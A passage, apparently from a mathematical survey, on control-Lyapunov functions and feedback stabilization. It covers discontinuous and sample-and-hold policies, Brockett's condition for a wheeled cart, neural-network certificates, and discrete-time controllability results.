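Clarke and colleagues used sample-and-hold solutions instead, an idea from Krasovskii and Subbotin's work on differential games. The controller follows a schedule of times 0 = t₀ < t₁ < t₂ < … that goes to infinity. At each time tᵢ it measures the state, computes uᵢ = k(x(tᵢ)) and holds that input constant until tᵢ₊₁. The tutorial *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (2009) notes that such solutions exist if, for each fixed input, f is continuous in x. Digital controllers work this way, and the survey *Nonsmooth stabilization and its computational aspects* (2020) calls the idea very simple to interpret.

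The policy k stabilizes the plant in this sense if a single function β, of the kind used to define stability, works for every pair 0 < ε < K. For each pair there must be a δ > 0 such that, whenever the gaps between measurements are shorter than δ and |x(0)| ≤ K,

|x(t)| ≤ max{β(K, t), ε} for all t ≥ 0.

In general, getting closer to the origin requires faster sampling, because an input held too long carries the state past the origin. Starting farther away may also require faster sampling, because the state can travel a long way between measurements. On the circles, any sampling schedule works. If the state is at the top of a circle at the first measurement and the policy applies u = −1, the state is to the right of the vertical axis by the next measurement, and the policy applies u = −1 again.

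### From the function to the policy

The proof builds the policy from V by steepest descent. Since V may have no gradient, Clarke and colleagues first replace it with

V_α(x) = min over y of [V(y) + |y − x|²/(2α²)].

As α goes to zero, V_α rises to V. Let y be a state that attains the minimum. Comparing y with other candidates shows that ζ = (x − y)/α² is a proximal subgradient of V at y. The CLF condition therefore guarantees an input u with ζ·f(y, u) ≤ −W(y). Because y is close to x, the same input makes ζ·f(x, u) negative, and the policy chooses the input that minimizes this product.

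Replacing V with V_α smooths convex corners but not concave ones. For V(x) = |x| on the line, V_α is the parabola x²/(2α²) between −α² and α². For V(x) = −|x|, V_α is −|x| − α²/2, which has the same corner as V. At that corner, the minimum is attained at two states, y = α² and y = −α², and picking one selects a side. The construction selects a side in the same way at the top of a circle, where V has no subgradient.

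One value of α is not enough for the whole space, so Clarke and colleagues divide the space into shells between level sets, with a smaller α and faster sampling in shells closer to the origin. Within each shell, V_α drops by at least a fixed amount per unit of time, so the state enters the next shell inward after a bounded time.

Rifford later found a shorter route using semiconcave functions. A function is semiconcave if, near each state, it is the sum of a concave function and a quadratic one. Its graph can have sharp ridges but no sharp valleys. The minimum of several smooth functions is semiconcave, for example. Lafferriere and Sontag's V is therefore semiconcave away from the origin, where it is the smaller of r²/(r + x₁) and r²/(r − x₁). Rifford proved that every asymptotically controllable plant has a CLF that is semiconcave away from the origin, provided that f is Lipschitz in the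 state and bounded near the origin. Such a CLF has a proximal subgradient only where it has a gradient, so the CLF condition needs checking only at those states.

Rifford (2002), in *Semiconcave control-Lyapunov functions and stabilizing feedbacks*, skips the smoothing altogether. At each state, let ζ be any limit of proximal subgradients at nearby states, and apply any input for which ζ·f(x, u) ≤ −W(x). The reason this works is that semiconcavity bounds V from above,

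V(y) ≤ V(x) + ζ·(y − x) + σ|y − x|²,

whereas a subgradient bounds it only from below. Rifford also shows how to rescale V so that W can be V itself. (For the circles with |u| ≤ 1, the function V·e^(−1/V) has this property.) If the controller then holds an input for a time h, V changes by at most −hV + Ch² for some constant C, which is negative when h is small. In the limit of ever faster sampling, V falls at least as fast as e^(−t).

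Continuous policies can also be useful on such plants. Rifford showed that if an asymptotically controllable plant is affine in the input and stands still when the input is zero, then some continuous policy keeps states that start near the origin near it and brings almost every state to the origin. On the circles, u = −x₁ is such a policy. States on the x₂-axis stay where they are, and all others converge to the origin. The rest points other than the origin are unstable, but states very close to them move away slowly. On the circle of diameter 1, a state that starts a millionth of a unit from the top needs about 14 time units to move well away from it.

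### Measurement errors at the top of a circle

The jumping policy can fail when measurements near the top are slightly wrong. Suppose the state is slightly to the left of the top, but a sensor places it slightly to the right. The policy then applies u = −1, which moves the state to the right, back over the top. If the next measurement errs in the other direction, the policy sends the state back again. If the errors keep alternating in this way, the state chatters around the top forever.

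Slower sampling prevents this. Near the top of the circle of diameter 1, x₁ moves at a speed of about 1. With sensor errors of up to 0.01 and a measurement every 0.001 time units, the state moves too little between measurements to leave the region where a sensor error can put it on the wrong side. With a measurement every 0.05 time units, a single hold moves it out of that region, even in the "wrong" direction, and from then on the sensor reports the correct side. Sontag proves more generally that, for every asymptotically controllable plant, a policy of the 1997 type brings all states within a chosen distance K of the origin to within a chosen ε of it, provided that the sampling is fast enough and the errors are small compared with the shortest gap between measurements. Exact convergence can't be guaranteed, because close to the origin even a small error is larger than the state.

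Errors in the applied input are less of a problem. On the circles, an input of −0.9 instead of −1 only slows the state down. Malisoff, Rifford and Sontag (2004), in *Global asymptotic controllability implies input-to-state stabilization*, design policies for affine plants that keep the effect of such errors in proportion to their size, in the sense of input-to-state stability.

Could some other policy tolerate small measurement errors however fast the sampling? Yuri Ledyaev and Sontag answered this at the end of the 1990s: such a policy exists if and only if the plant has a continuously differentiable CLF. If it has one, steepest descent on V is robust. With a measurement error e, the policy applies k(x + e), and

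∇V(x)·f(x, k(x + e)) ≈ ∇V(x + e)·f(x + e, k(x + e)) < 0.

The approximation relies on ∇V and f being continuous, but k may be discontinuous. In the other direction, a plant with measurement errors can in effect follow any average of the velocities that k commands at nearby states. If all the resulting paths converge, a converse theorem for systems with many possible velocities at each state gives a smooth V.

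Motion along circles has no smooth control-Lyapunov function, so no policy is robust in this sense. The remedies are to limit the sampling rate or to give the controller a memory. Ledyaev and Sontag describe a controller that runs an internal model of the plant and resets it when the measurements differ too much from the model's predictions.

Here "robust" means tolerating small errors in measurement and input under arbitrarily fast sampling, and a "continuous policy" may jump at the origin. The results are related as follows.

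```
continuous policy  ⇒  smooth CLF      ⇔  robust policy
                          ⇓
                      continuous CLF  ⇔  some policy  ⇔  asymptotically controllable
```

The circles show that the downward arrow cannot be reversed. By Artstein's theorem, the top-left arrow can be reversed for plants that are affine in the input, but not in general. The three-input plant of the previous section has a smooth CLF and hence a robust policy, but that policy has to be discontinuous.

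### Networks as candidates for V

A network built from smooth functions such as tanh computes a smooth V, so on the circles it cannot be a CLF, whatever its size and training. Each circle contains at least one state where no input lowers V. The training loss may not reveal this. *Lyapunov-Net* (2021) trains a network V together with a network controller u by minimising the average, over a region, of

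(max{0, ∇V(x)·f(x, u(x)) + γ|x|})²,

where γ is a positive constant that sets the desired rate of decrease. At the highest point of V on a circle, the first term is zero and the penalty is (γ|x|)². But the states where V fails to fall may form only a thin strip, which adds little to the average and which randomly sampled test states may miss.

A ReLU network can have a ridge. *First-order conditions for the optimal control of learning-informed nonsmooth PDEs* (2022) states the general fact that ReLU networks compute exactly the continuous functions made of finitely many affine pieces. One such function is a CLF for the circles:

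V = |x₁| + |x₂| + 2·max(0, |x₂| − |x₁|).

This example comes from a direct calculation, not from the literature. In the quarter-plane where both coordinates are positive, V is x₁ + x₂ below the diagonal and 3x₂ − x₁ above it. With u = −1, its rate of change is −(x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − x₂²) below the diagonal and −(x₂² + 6x₁x₂ − x₁²) above it, and each expression is at most −r² in its region. The other quarters are mirror images. Near the x₂-axis, V equals 3|x₂| − |x₁|, which has the ridge that the plant requires. V also has valleys along the x₁-axis and the two diagonals, but trajectories do not get stuck in them because the same input lowers V on both sides.

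A ReLU V always has valleys. Near the origin, its level sets are closed polygons. Every closed polygon has corners that point outward, and V has a valley at those corners. Rifford's shortcut for semiconcave functions therefore does not apply, and the creases need to be checked as well as the gradient inside each affine piece, as the trap in |x₁| + |x₂| shows.

A stricter check uses Clarke's generalized gradient, which at a crease contains the gradients of the adjoining pieces and all their weighted averages. For each of these vectors, some input must produce a velocity whose inner product with the vector is negative. Rifford proved that a plant has a Lipschitz V that passes this check if and only if it has a smooth CLF. The circle system has no smooth CLF, so every ReLU V fails the check somewhere. The V above fails on the x₂-axis, where the gradients (−1, 3) and (1, 3) average to (0, 3),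 which is perpendicular to every available velocity. A program that applies the stricter check would reject this V even though it is a valid CLF in Sontag's sense.

Allowing creases in V does not help if the controller is an ordinary ReLU or tanh network. These networks compute continuous policies, which leave a rest point on every circle, so a certificate of convergence from all states would be false. A network that only chooses between u = −1 and u = 1, as a classifier does, can represent the jumping policy exactly, but the closed loop may then chatter. *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) looks for a ReLU controller and a certificate V together, for plants x' = f(x) + Gu with a piecewise-linear f and a constant matrix G. If the search succeeds, the closed loop is continuous, so by Kurzweil's theorem it also has a smooth Lyapunov function. The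 advantage of a piecewise-affine V here is computational, because if V, f and the controller are all affine on a bounded piece with flat sides, V' is also affine there and reaches its maximum at a corner.

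## A shopping cart: a controllable system that no continuous policy can stabilize

The circles of the previous section come from a vehicle. Sontag describes a shopping cart with two fixed back wheels and a castor in front. Suppose that someone turns the cart until it is tangent to the circle that runs through its position and touches the x₁-axis at the origin, and then drives it only along that circle. Its position then moves as in Artstein's plant. Without this restriction the cart has three state variables, the position (x₁, x₂) of the midpoint between the back wheels and the heading θ, and two inputs:

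x₁' = u₁cos θ, x₂' = u₁sin θ, θ' = u₂.

The input u₁ drives the cart forward or backward, and u₂ turns it. The wheels do not slip, so the cart always moves parallel to its heading. Roboticists call the same equations the "unicycle" and use them for many wheeled robots. At the origin, the cart is at x₁ = x₂ = 0 and faces along the x₁-axis.

The cart cannot slide sideways, but it can correct a sideways offset by turning and driving. Suppose it stands at (0, 0.01, 0), facing the right way but 0.01 too far to the left. It can reach the origin by turning right 5.7 degrees, driving forward 0.1, turning back and reversing 0.0995. For a small sideways offset δ, the turn (in radians) and the forward drive are each about √δ. Turning and driving straight remove the other errors, so the cart is controllable to the origin. It is also asymptotically controllable, because √δ goes to zero with δ, so starts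 near the origin need only small excursions.

### Brockett's condition

In 1983 Roger Brockett refuted the conjecture, often repeated at the time, that a reasonable form of controllability near a state guarantees a stabilizing policy (Kvalheim and Koditschek, 2021, *Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilization and Safety*). He proved that if a continuous policy stabilizes x' = f(x, u) at the origin, then the velocities f(x, u) available at states near the origin, with inputs near zero, cover a neighbourhood of zero, so the plant must be able to move slowly in every direction.

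With one state variable, this follows from the intermediate value theorem. The velocity of a stable closed loop is positive to the left of the origin and negative to the right, so it takes every value close to zero. For more variables, Brockett used a Lyapunov function. Suppose a continuous policy k stabilizes the plant, and write F(x) = f(x, k(x)).

1. Kurzweil's theorem supplies a smooth Lyapunov function V for the closed loop. Take a small sublevel set B of V. On its boundary ∇V·F is negative, and because the boundary is closed and bounded, ∇V·F is at most some −m there.
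2. Subtract a constant vector p from the velocity. If p is so short that |∇V·p| < m on the boundary, then ∇V·(F − p) is still negative there, and no path of x' = F(x) − p can leave B.
3. Following these paths for a short time h gives a continuous map from B into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the map sends some state x_h to itself. (Brouwer's theorem is about balls, and B may have another shape. But the original closed loop carries a larger ball continuously into B, and that is enough.)
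4. The path from x_h is back at x_h after time h, so its average velocity is zero. As h goes to zero, the states x_h accumulate at a state x̄ in B where F(x̄) − p = 0.

The input k(x̄) therefore produces the velocity p at x̄. Since p was any short vector and B can be as small as we like, the condition follows.

The cart fails this condition. At a heading within 90 degrees of zero, it cannot have the velocity (0, ε, 0) with ε ≠ 0, because the first component, u₁cos θ, is zero only if u₁ = 0, and then the second component is zero too. The restriction to states near the origin matters, because a cart facing along the x₂-axis can move in that direction.

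Sontag shows by the same argument that no continuous policy can stabilize a plant x' = u₁g₁(x) + … + u_m g_m(x) that has fewer inputs than state variables and whose vectors g₁(0), …, g_m(0) are linearly independent. If the vectors are not independent, a continuous policy can sometimes stabilize the plant. For example, the plant x₁' = x₁u, x₂' = x₂u has one input and two state variables, and u = −(x₁² + x₂²) stabilizes it.

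### What a continuous network can still do

ReLU and tanh networks compute Lipschitz policies, so the closed loop has exactly one path from each state and Brockett's theorem applies. No such network can make the cart asymptotically stable at the origin, whatever its size or training. For x' = x + u³, the obstacle was the network's finite slope, and a cube root in the last step removed it. But no continuous last step can stabilize the cart, because Brockett's theorem holds even when paths are not unique, as Orsi, Praly and Mareels showed in 2003.

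One natural policy can leave the cart stuck beside the origin. Let s = x₁cos θ + x₂sin θ be the distance by which the cart is ahead of the origin, measured along its heading. The policy u₁ = −s, u₂ = −θ drives the cart back toward the origin and turns it to θ = 0. Half the squared distance to the origin, ½(x₁² + x₂²), changes at the rate u₁s = −s², so the cart's distance from the origin never increases. But both inputs are zero at every state (0, x₂, 0), so a cart that starts there with x₂ ≠ 0 never moves.

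Aiming for a small ball around the target instead of the target itself does not avoid the problem. Kvalheim and Koditschek extended Brockett's condition to closed and bounded target sets whose Euler characteristic is not zero, and showed that no continuous policy with unique paths can make such a set asymptotically stable for the cart. The Euler characteristic of a set divided into cells (points, edges, faces and so on) is the number of even-dimensional cells minus the number of odd-dimensional ones. It is 0 for a circle but 1 for a point or a solid ball, so the result rules out stabilizing a ball of radius 0.01 as well as the point at its centre.

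A circle is possible, and this is one way in which a policy can look good in simulation. The calculation is easier in other coordinates. With y₁ = θ, y₂ = s, y₃ = θs − 2q and the inputs v₁ = u₂, v₂ = u₁ − u₂q, the cart becomes Brockett's own example, the nonholonomic integrator:

y₁' = v₁, y₂' = v₂, y₃' = y₁v₂ − y₂v₁.

("Nonholonomic" means that the plant can eventually reach every state but cannot move in every direction at once.) For a close relative of this plant, Jongeneel, Scolamiero and Johansson (2026), in *On Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilizability*, give a smooth policy that steers almost every state to a circle. Adapted to the integrator and a circle of radius r, with ρ = y₁² + y₂², it reads

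v₁ = y₂y₃ − y₁(ρ − r²), v₂ = −y₁y₃ − y₂(ρ − r²).

Substitution gives ρ' = −2ρ(ρ − r²) and y₃' = −ρy₃. From every state off the y₃-axis, ρ tends to r² and y₃ tends to zero, so the distance from the origin tends to r. States on the axis never move, but randomly drawn starts practically never fall there. With r = 0.1, a long enough simulation would show a final error of 0.1 from practically every random start. A network could learn such a policy, but a certificate that it converges to the origin would be false.

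### A policy with a clock

Brockett's theorem concerns policies that depend only on the state. In 1992 Jean-Michel Coron proved that many plants that stand still under zero input have a smooth stabilizing policy u = k(t, x), which also depends on time. For the cart, one more term in the policy above is enough:

u₁ = −s, u₂ = −θ + q cos t.

The cart now swings its heading from side to side, with an amplitude proportional to its sideways offset. The distance from the origin still never grows, and it could stop shrinking permanently only if s stayed zero. The cart would then be at rest, with a constant heading and a constant q, so −θ + q cos t would have to be zero at all times, which is impossible unless q = 0. A version of LaSalle's invariance principle for periodic systems turns this argument into a proof of convergence.

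The cost is speed. Averaging over one swing shows that, near the target, a sideways offset a shrinks at the rate a³/8, so it decays only like 2/√t. Going from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 40,000 time units, or more than 6,000 swings. (The policy and these figures come from a direct calculation.)

Better tuning cannot make the convergence exponential as long as the policy is Lipschitz. Suppose that |v| ≤ L|y| and that the integrator's state satisfies |y(t)| ≤ M|y(0)|e^(−λt). Since |y₃'| ≤ |y||v| ≤ L|y|², the total change in y₃ is at most LM²|y(0)|²/(2λ). Starting from (0, 0, δ), y₃ has to change by δ to reach the origin, but the bound is LM²δ²/(2λ), which is less than δ when δ > 0 is small enough. A certificate for such a policy also has to hold at every phase of the swing, which adds a dimension to the verification.

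### Memory and jumps

A clock is a simple form of memory, but not every form of memory helps. A recurrent network adds internal variables and can set their rates of change freely. The enlarged system still cannot slide sideways, so it also fails Brockett's condition if the internal variables must settle at fixed values. A clock's phase never settles but keeps running around a circle, and the target set, which combines the origin with all phases, has Euler characteristic zero.

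Hybrid controllers store a discrete variable, such as the current step of the parking manoeuvre. A controller that has started turning right, for example, finishes the turn even if a noisy measurement now indicates that left is better. This makes the proof harder, because a certificate has to cover every step and every switch and show that the offset shrinks from one manoeuvre to the next.

Without memory, the policy has to jump. Malisoff and Sontag, in *Asymptotic Controllability and Input-to-State Stabilization*, construct such a policy for the integrator from the CLF

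V = (r − |y₃|)² + y₃², where r = √(y₁² + y₂²).

Near the y₃-axis, V is close to 2y₃² − 2r|y₃|, so it has a sharp ridge along the axis and decreases in every direction away from it. These directions are equally good, so the choice among them is arbitrary. At (0, 0, 1), the policy applies v = (0, 3). Under sample-and-hold, this policy stabilizes the integrator, with the same restriction on sensor errors as for the circles. By Ledyaev and Sontag's theorem, no policy that depends only on the state can avoid such a restriction, because the integrator has no smooth CLF either.

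Discontinuous policies also fail under Filippov's definition of a solution, which allows the velocity at a jump to be any average of the nearby velocities. The cart's available velocities at each state are parallel to its heading, and averages over shrinking neighbourhoods are parallel to it in the limit, so the cart still cannot slide sideways. Converse theorems give a smooth V for Filippov solutions too, so an argument like Brockett's still applies.

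Filippov solutions do help some plants that fail Brockett's condition for a different reason. For example, x' = u with inputs of length exactly 1 fails because the plant cannot move slowly, yet u = −x/|x| brings every state to the origin in finite time. Jongeneel and colleagues replace Brockett's condition with the requirement that, near the target, the available velocities point in every direction, whatever their length. This condition is necessary even for policies that jump at the target. The nonholonomic integrator fails it because no input moves the system in the direction (0, 0, 1).

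### Random policies

Noise can replace the clock. In *Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning*, Elamvazhuthi (2026) uses the drive rule u₁ = −10s without deliberate steering and adds random disturbances of strength D to both inputs. All simulated vehicles start at (2, 0) with their heading perpendicular to the direction of the origin, so s = 0. They would never move without noise, but the noise makes their headings drift, so the drive rule takes effect and the vehicles gather around the origin.

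The probability distribution of the vehicles converges to a bell-shaped cloud of positions with all headings equally likely, although no single vehicle ever comes to rest. By Elamvazhuthi's formula for the cloud, 90% of the vehicles are eventually within 0.21 of the origin for D = 0.1, within 0.68 for D = 1 and within 1.36 for D = 4. Weaker noise gives a tighter cloud but takes longer to turn the vehicles.

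This convergence also has a Lyapunov function, defined on probability densities instead of states. If p is the current density and p* the target density, the integral of (p − p*)²/p* decays exponentially if the vehicles stay in a bounded region and the inputs can steer them between any two states in it. The simulation has no boundary, so the theory does not strictly cover it.

In the same notes, Elamvazhuthi trains a network to control this vehicle. Simulated vehicles start at the target and spread out under random inputs, and the network learns to reverse the spreading, as diffusion models do when they generate images. The resulting policy is deterministic but depends on time and runs only up to a fixed time T, so Brockett's theorem does not apply. In a test among round obstacles, the network steers vehicles from many starting points toward the target. Elamvazhuthi plots their paths but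 does not report their final distances from the target.

A simpler plant in the notes, x' = u, shows why the end of the trajectory is hard. The exact reversal is u = −x/(2(T − t)), which gives x(t) = √(1 − t/T)·x(0). The state reaches zero at time T, but the gain 1/(2(T − t)) grows without limit as t approaches T. If T = 1 and the network's Lipschitz constant is 50, the network can follow the formula until 0.01 time units before the end, when a tenth of the initial distance is left. If it then keeps its gain at 50, it finishes at about 6% of the initial distance.

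### Sharper tests

Brockett's condition is necessary for a continuous stabilizing policy to exist, but not sufficient. Motion along circles satisfies it, although no continuous policy stabilizes that system. In 1990 Coron found a stronger necessary condition, which is easiest to picture with two state variables. As the state goes once around the origin, the velocity of a stable closed loop also turns exactly once. To pass Coron's test, the plant must be able to produce such a turn near the origin without its velocity ever vanishing. With z = x₁ + ix₂, the circle system is z' = z²u. The input u cannot change sign without stopping the plant, so the velocity turns twice for each turn of the state, and the system fails the test.

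*Obstructions to Asymptotic Stabilization* (Kvalheim, 2022) compares whole velocity fields. If two fields make the same set asymptotically stable, one can be deformed into the other near the set without creating a rest point outside the set. For a target point, this means that the closed loop must be deformable into x' = −x. For a periodic orbit, the test can be uninformative, because any two fields that run around the orbit in the same direction pass it, whether the orbit attracts or repels.

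Similar obstructions arise in safety problems. A control barrier function certifies that some input can keep the state inside a safe set, much as a CLF certifies that some input can bring it closer to a target. De Sa and Ames (2026), in *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions*, study x' = x + u in the plane, with inputs of length exactly 1 and the unit disc as the safe set. The disc has a barrier function, but no continuous policy satisfies the barrier condition throughout it. Jongeneel and colleagues point out that u = −x/|x|, which jumps only at the centre, keeps the state in the disc.

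None of these tests is sufficient. Christopherson and Jafari (2026), in *A Refinement in Čech Cohomology of Coron's Necessary Condition*, recall Coron's own example,

x₁' = x₃²(x₁ − x₂), x₂' = x₃²(x₂ − x₃), x₃' = u,

which passes Coron's test although no continuous policy stabilizes it. They propose a stronger test, under which the state-input pairs with nonzero velocity must form a set with the same cohomology as a sphere (roughly, the same pattern of pieces and holes). As stated, this cannot be a necessary condition. For Sontag's plant x₁' = x₁u, x₂' = x₂u, the set falls into two separate pieces, one with u > 0 and one with u < 0, whereas the sphere in question is a circle and has only one. Yet a continuous policy stabilizes that plant.

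An even simpler system passes the tests of Brockett, Coron and Kvalheim, although it cannot be stabilized. In the plane, x' = x has no input, and every state other than the origin moves away from the origin. It passes because gradually turning all velocities through 180 degrees deforms it into x' = −x without creating a new rest point. Kvalheim leaves open whether there is a necessary and sufficient condition from which a computer could construct a smooth stabilizing policy.

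## A point mass pushed at fixed intervals: the equivalence in discrete time

A computer that controls a machine measures the state and sets the input once per interval, so in effect it controls a discrete-time plant x⁺ = f(x, u), where x⁺ is the state one interval later. Simulators also advance in steps, and many certificates for learned controllers are stated for plants of this form. In discrete time, the Lyapunov condition needs no gradient. V is a Lyapunov function for the closed loop x⁺ = F(x) if V(F(x)) < V(x) at every state other than the origin. It is a CLF for the plant if at each of those states some input u gives V(f(x, u)) < V(x).

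Consider a mass that slides along a line without friction. It coasts for one interval, and then a short push changes its velocity by u. If x is its position and v the distance it covers per interval,

x⁺ = x + v, v⁺ = v + u.

The policy u = −x − 2v turns the state (x, v) into (x + v, −x − v). The new velocity is the negative of the new position, so the mass reaches position zero in the next interval, and the next push stops it there. The mass therefore reaches the origin in two steps from every state.

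From (1, 0) the path is (1, 0), (1, −1), (0, 0). The squared distance from the origin goes from 1 up to 2 and then to 0, so it is not a Lyapunov function. (A certificate can also tolerate such a rise by asking only for a decrease over several steps.) Massera's remedy was to add up the distance over the whole future, and here the future is short:

V = (x² + v²) + 2(x + v)² = 3x² + 4xv + 3v².

Along the path, V takes the values 3, 2, 0. Each step removes the term for the state the mass has just left, so V falls by exactly that state's x² + v². For any linear closed loop z⁺ = Az, *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* gives the matching matrix equation, AᵀPA − P = −Q. For any given positive definite Q, this equation has a positive definite solution P exactly when the loop is asymptotically stable, and zᵀPz is then a Lyapunov function. The V above is zᵀPz for Q = I.

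This V is also a CLF, but the greedy policy, which chooses each push to minimize V after one step, is slower than the two-step policy. The greedy push is u = −(2/3)x − (5/3)v. Starting from (1, 0), it reduces V from 3 to 5/3 and then to 5/27, and the mass approaches the origin without ever reaching it.

### When the model of the step is wrong

Many digital controllers hold a force constant over the interval instead of delivering a push at its end. The mass then obeys x⁺ = x + v + u/2, v⁺ = v + u, and the old policy gives

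x⁺ = x/2, v⁺ = −x − v.

A mass that starts at (0, 1) moves a quarter of a unit away, returns to zero with velocity −1, then repeats this on the other side forever, so every measured position is zero. Shortening the interval to h doesn't help if the designer recomputes the two-step policy as u = −x/h² − 2v/h, because the velocity still changes sign at each step. The policy u = −x − (3/2)v, designed for the held force with h = 1, brings the mass to rest at the origin in two steps.

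Nesic and Teel (2004) rule out such failures by giving conditions under which a controller that stabilizes a family of approximate discrete-time models also stabilizes the exact model, provided the interval is short enough. Without such an argument, a certificate for x⁺ = f(x, u) applies only to that particular f, and only at the measurement times.

### Arriving in finitely many steps

Suppose that, for some fixed N, each state of a nonlinear plant x⁺ = f(x, u) has a sequence of N inputs that brings it exactly to the origin. Hanba (2017), in *Controllability to the origin implies state-feedback stabilizability for discrete-time nonlinear systems*, proved that some policy u = k(x) then also brings every state to the origin in at most N steps. The origin must be an equilibrium, f(0, 0) = 0, but f need not be continuous.

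The proof sorts states by how many steps they need to reach the origin. Let A₀ contain only the origin, and let A_k be the set of states from which some input leads into A_(k−1) in one step. By assumption, A_N is the whole space. For each state, take the smallest k such that A_k contains it, and let the policy apply any input that leads into A_(k−1). Then k drops by at least one per step and reaches zero after at most N steps. For the point mass, A₁ is the line x + v = 0 and A₂ is the whole plane. The only push that takes a given state to that line is u = −x − 2v, so the construction recovers the policy above.

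Usually there are many inputs to choose from, and Hanba uses the axiom of choice to pick one for each state. Neighbouring states need not receive similar inputs, so the policy may be highly discontinuous, and it may tolerate no disturbance at all. For example, let x⁺ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1. A state between 1 and 2 needs two steps to reach 0, and the construction allows a policy that sends all such states to exactly 1, and from there to 0. Now add a disturbance of 0.001 at every step. The state lands at 1.001, where the policy applies u = −0.001. The disturbance cancels this input, so the state stays at 1.001 forever. Choosing u = −1 would have avoided this.

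Hanba's other theorem assumes a weaker property, that from every state some input sequence makes the state converge to the origin. It also assumes that f is continuously differentiable and that, for some N, the derivative of the state after N steps with respect to the N inputs has full rank n, the number of state variables, whenever the starting state and the inputs are near zero. The theorem concludes that some policy reaches the origin in finitely many steps, though the number may depend on the starting state. By the implicit function theorem, the rank condition implies that every state in some ball around the origin can be driven to the origin in N steps. From every other state, some input sequence leads into that ball in finitely many steps, so the sets A_k together fill the space, and the existence of the policy follows as before.

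For the point mass, the state after two steps is (x + 2v + u₀, v + u₀ + u₁). Its derivative with respect to (u₀, u₁) has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the rank is 2. Convergence alone is not enough, since the state of the plant x⁺ = x/2 converges to the origin even though the input has no effect on it. Hanba points out that the rank condition can be checked for a given f, though this is laborious, while controllability usually has to be assumed.

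Neither theorem promises that states near the origin stay near it or that the inputs stay moderate. Hanba's own example is

x⁺ = π⌊K/x²⌋ + sin(πx)·u for x ≠ 0, and x⁺ = 0 for x = 0,

where K ≥ 1 and the brackets round down. Every state can reach the origin in at most two steps. But with K = 1, a state at 0.1 needs an input of about −1,017 to avoid being thrown to 314, and the required input grows without limit as the state approaches zero. The plant is controllable to the origin but not asymptotically controllable.

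For homogeneous plants, whose equations keep their form when state and input are rescaled together, Tuna and Teel state in *Regulating discrete-time homogeneous systems under arbitrary switching* that controllability to the origin is equivalent to the existence of a control Lyapunov function (CLF). Rescaling turns a path that starts far from the origin into one that starts near it and makes a correspondingly smaller excursion.

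### A smooth function for every asymptotically controllable plant

Kellett and Teel (2004), in *Discrete-time asymptotic controllability implies smooth control-Lyapunov function*, proved the discrete-time counterpart of Sontag's theorem of 1983, with a stronger conclusion. Messina, Tuna and Teel, in *Robust stabilization of discrete-time nonlinear systems by certainty equivalence output feedback*, give a version for plants with these assumptions:

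- The function f is continuous.
- There are a function β of the kind used to define stability, a continuous function α that increases from α(0) = 0, and a constant μ ≥ 0. From every starting state, some input sequence satisfies |x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) and |u(k)| ≤ α(|x(k)|) + μ at every step k.

Then there is a smooth V, zero at the origin, positive elsewhere and growing without limit, such that at every state some input with |u| ≤ α(|x|) + μ gives

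V(f(x, u)) ≤ V(x)/e.

The cap on the input depends on the current state, whereas in the continuous-time definition it depended on the starting state. Kellett and Teel state their theorem in terms of the set of possible next states. This set must be nonempty, closed and bounded, and vary continuously with x, except at the target, where a one-sided form of continuity is enough. The target can be any closed set.

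Raising V to a suitable power achieves the factor 1/e. Under the two-step policy, the point mass's V falls to at most 0.8 of its value, because V is at most 5(x² + v²). V⁵ therefore falls to at most 0.33 of its value, which is below 1/e.

In continuous time the theorem would be false, since motion along circles is asymptotically controllable and has no smooth CLF. Kellett (2015), in *Complete Lyapunov Functions and Control*, names sample-and-hold, and with it discrete time, as the way out for that system. A direct calculation shows how it works. Hold the input for an interval h, with |u| ≤ 1. One step leaves x₂/r² unchanged and changes x₁/r² by −hu, and the squares of these two quantities add up to 1/r². With u = −1 where x₁ ≥ 0 and u = 1 elsewhere, a step therefore turns r² into

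r²/(1 + 2h|x₁| + h²r²).

This is smaller than r² at every state except the origin, so the squared distance is a smooth CLF for the sampled plant. It fails in continuous time because its rate of change is zero at the top of each circle, but a step of finite length carries the state off the top. On the circle of diameter 1, a step with h = 0.1 lowers r² from 1 to 0.990. The drop is about h², or h per unit of time, which goes to zero as the sampling gets faster.

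More generally, the discrete-time condition compares values of V at two states, and small changes to V cannot upset a comparison that holds with room to spare. Suppose that V satisfies the condition with the factor 1/e and that another function Ṽ differs from V by at most ε. Then

Ṽ(f(x, u)) ≤ V(x)/e + ε ≤ Ṽ(x)/e + (1 + 1/e)ε,

so Ṽ still falls wherever it exceeds about 2.2ε. A continuous V can therefore be rounded off into a smooth one, with ever smaller changes closer to the origin. In continuous time the condition concerns slopes, and rounding off a ridge, however slightly, creates a state where the slope across it is zero.

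### Policies that still have to jump

The smooth CLF does not guarantee a continuous stabilizing policy. On the sampled circles, a continuous policy without a rest point on a circle has constant sign there, so it moves every state around that circle in the same direction. Because |u| ≤ 1 keeps the steps short, a state that starts close to the origin on the wrong side must make a large excursion, passing near the top of the circle.

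Meadows and colleagues (1995), in *Receding horizon control and discontinuous state-feedback stabilization*, studied discontinuous policies in discrete time, and Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, take from them a plant that has become notorious:

x₁⁺ = x₁ + u, x₂⁺ = x₂ + u³.

The point mass can reach the origin in three steps from every state. For example, the inputs 0.55, 0.55 and −1.10 bring it there from (0, 1). From (0, δ), the required inputs are proportional to the cube root of δ, so small errors need only small inputs. The system satisfies Kellett and Teel's assumptions and has a smooth CLF. It fails Hanba's rank condition because u³ has zero slope at u = 0. That condition is therefore not necessary for reaching the origin.

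No continuous policy can stabilize this plant. As on the circles, a continuous stabilizing policy could not be zero at any state near the origin except the origin, so it would have the same sign at all those other states, say positive. Then x₁ could only grow, and a state with x₁ > 0 would never converge to the origin.

Allan and Rawlings control the plant by model predictive control (MPC), which plans a sequence of inputs, applies the first and plans again at the next step. Each plan minimises the sum of |x|² + u² over three steps that end at the origin. The minimum cost is a Lyapunov function, but it jumps across the curve x₂ = x₁³/9. At (3, 3), which lies on the curve, three inputs of −1 lead through (2, 2) and (1, 1) to the origin at a cost of 31. Just below that point, no three inputs of the same sign reach the origin, and the cost exceeds 600. A continuous network trained to reproduce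 this cost could not match the jump, even though a different, smooth CLF exists.

### Robustness and the two networks

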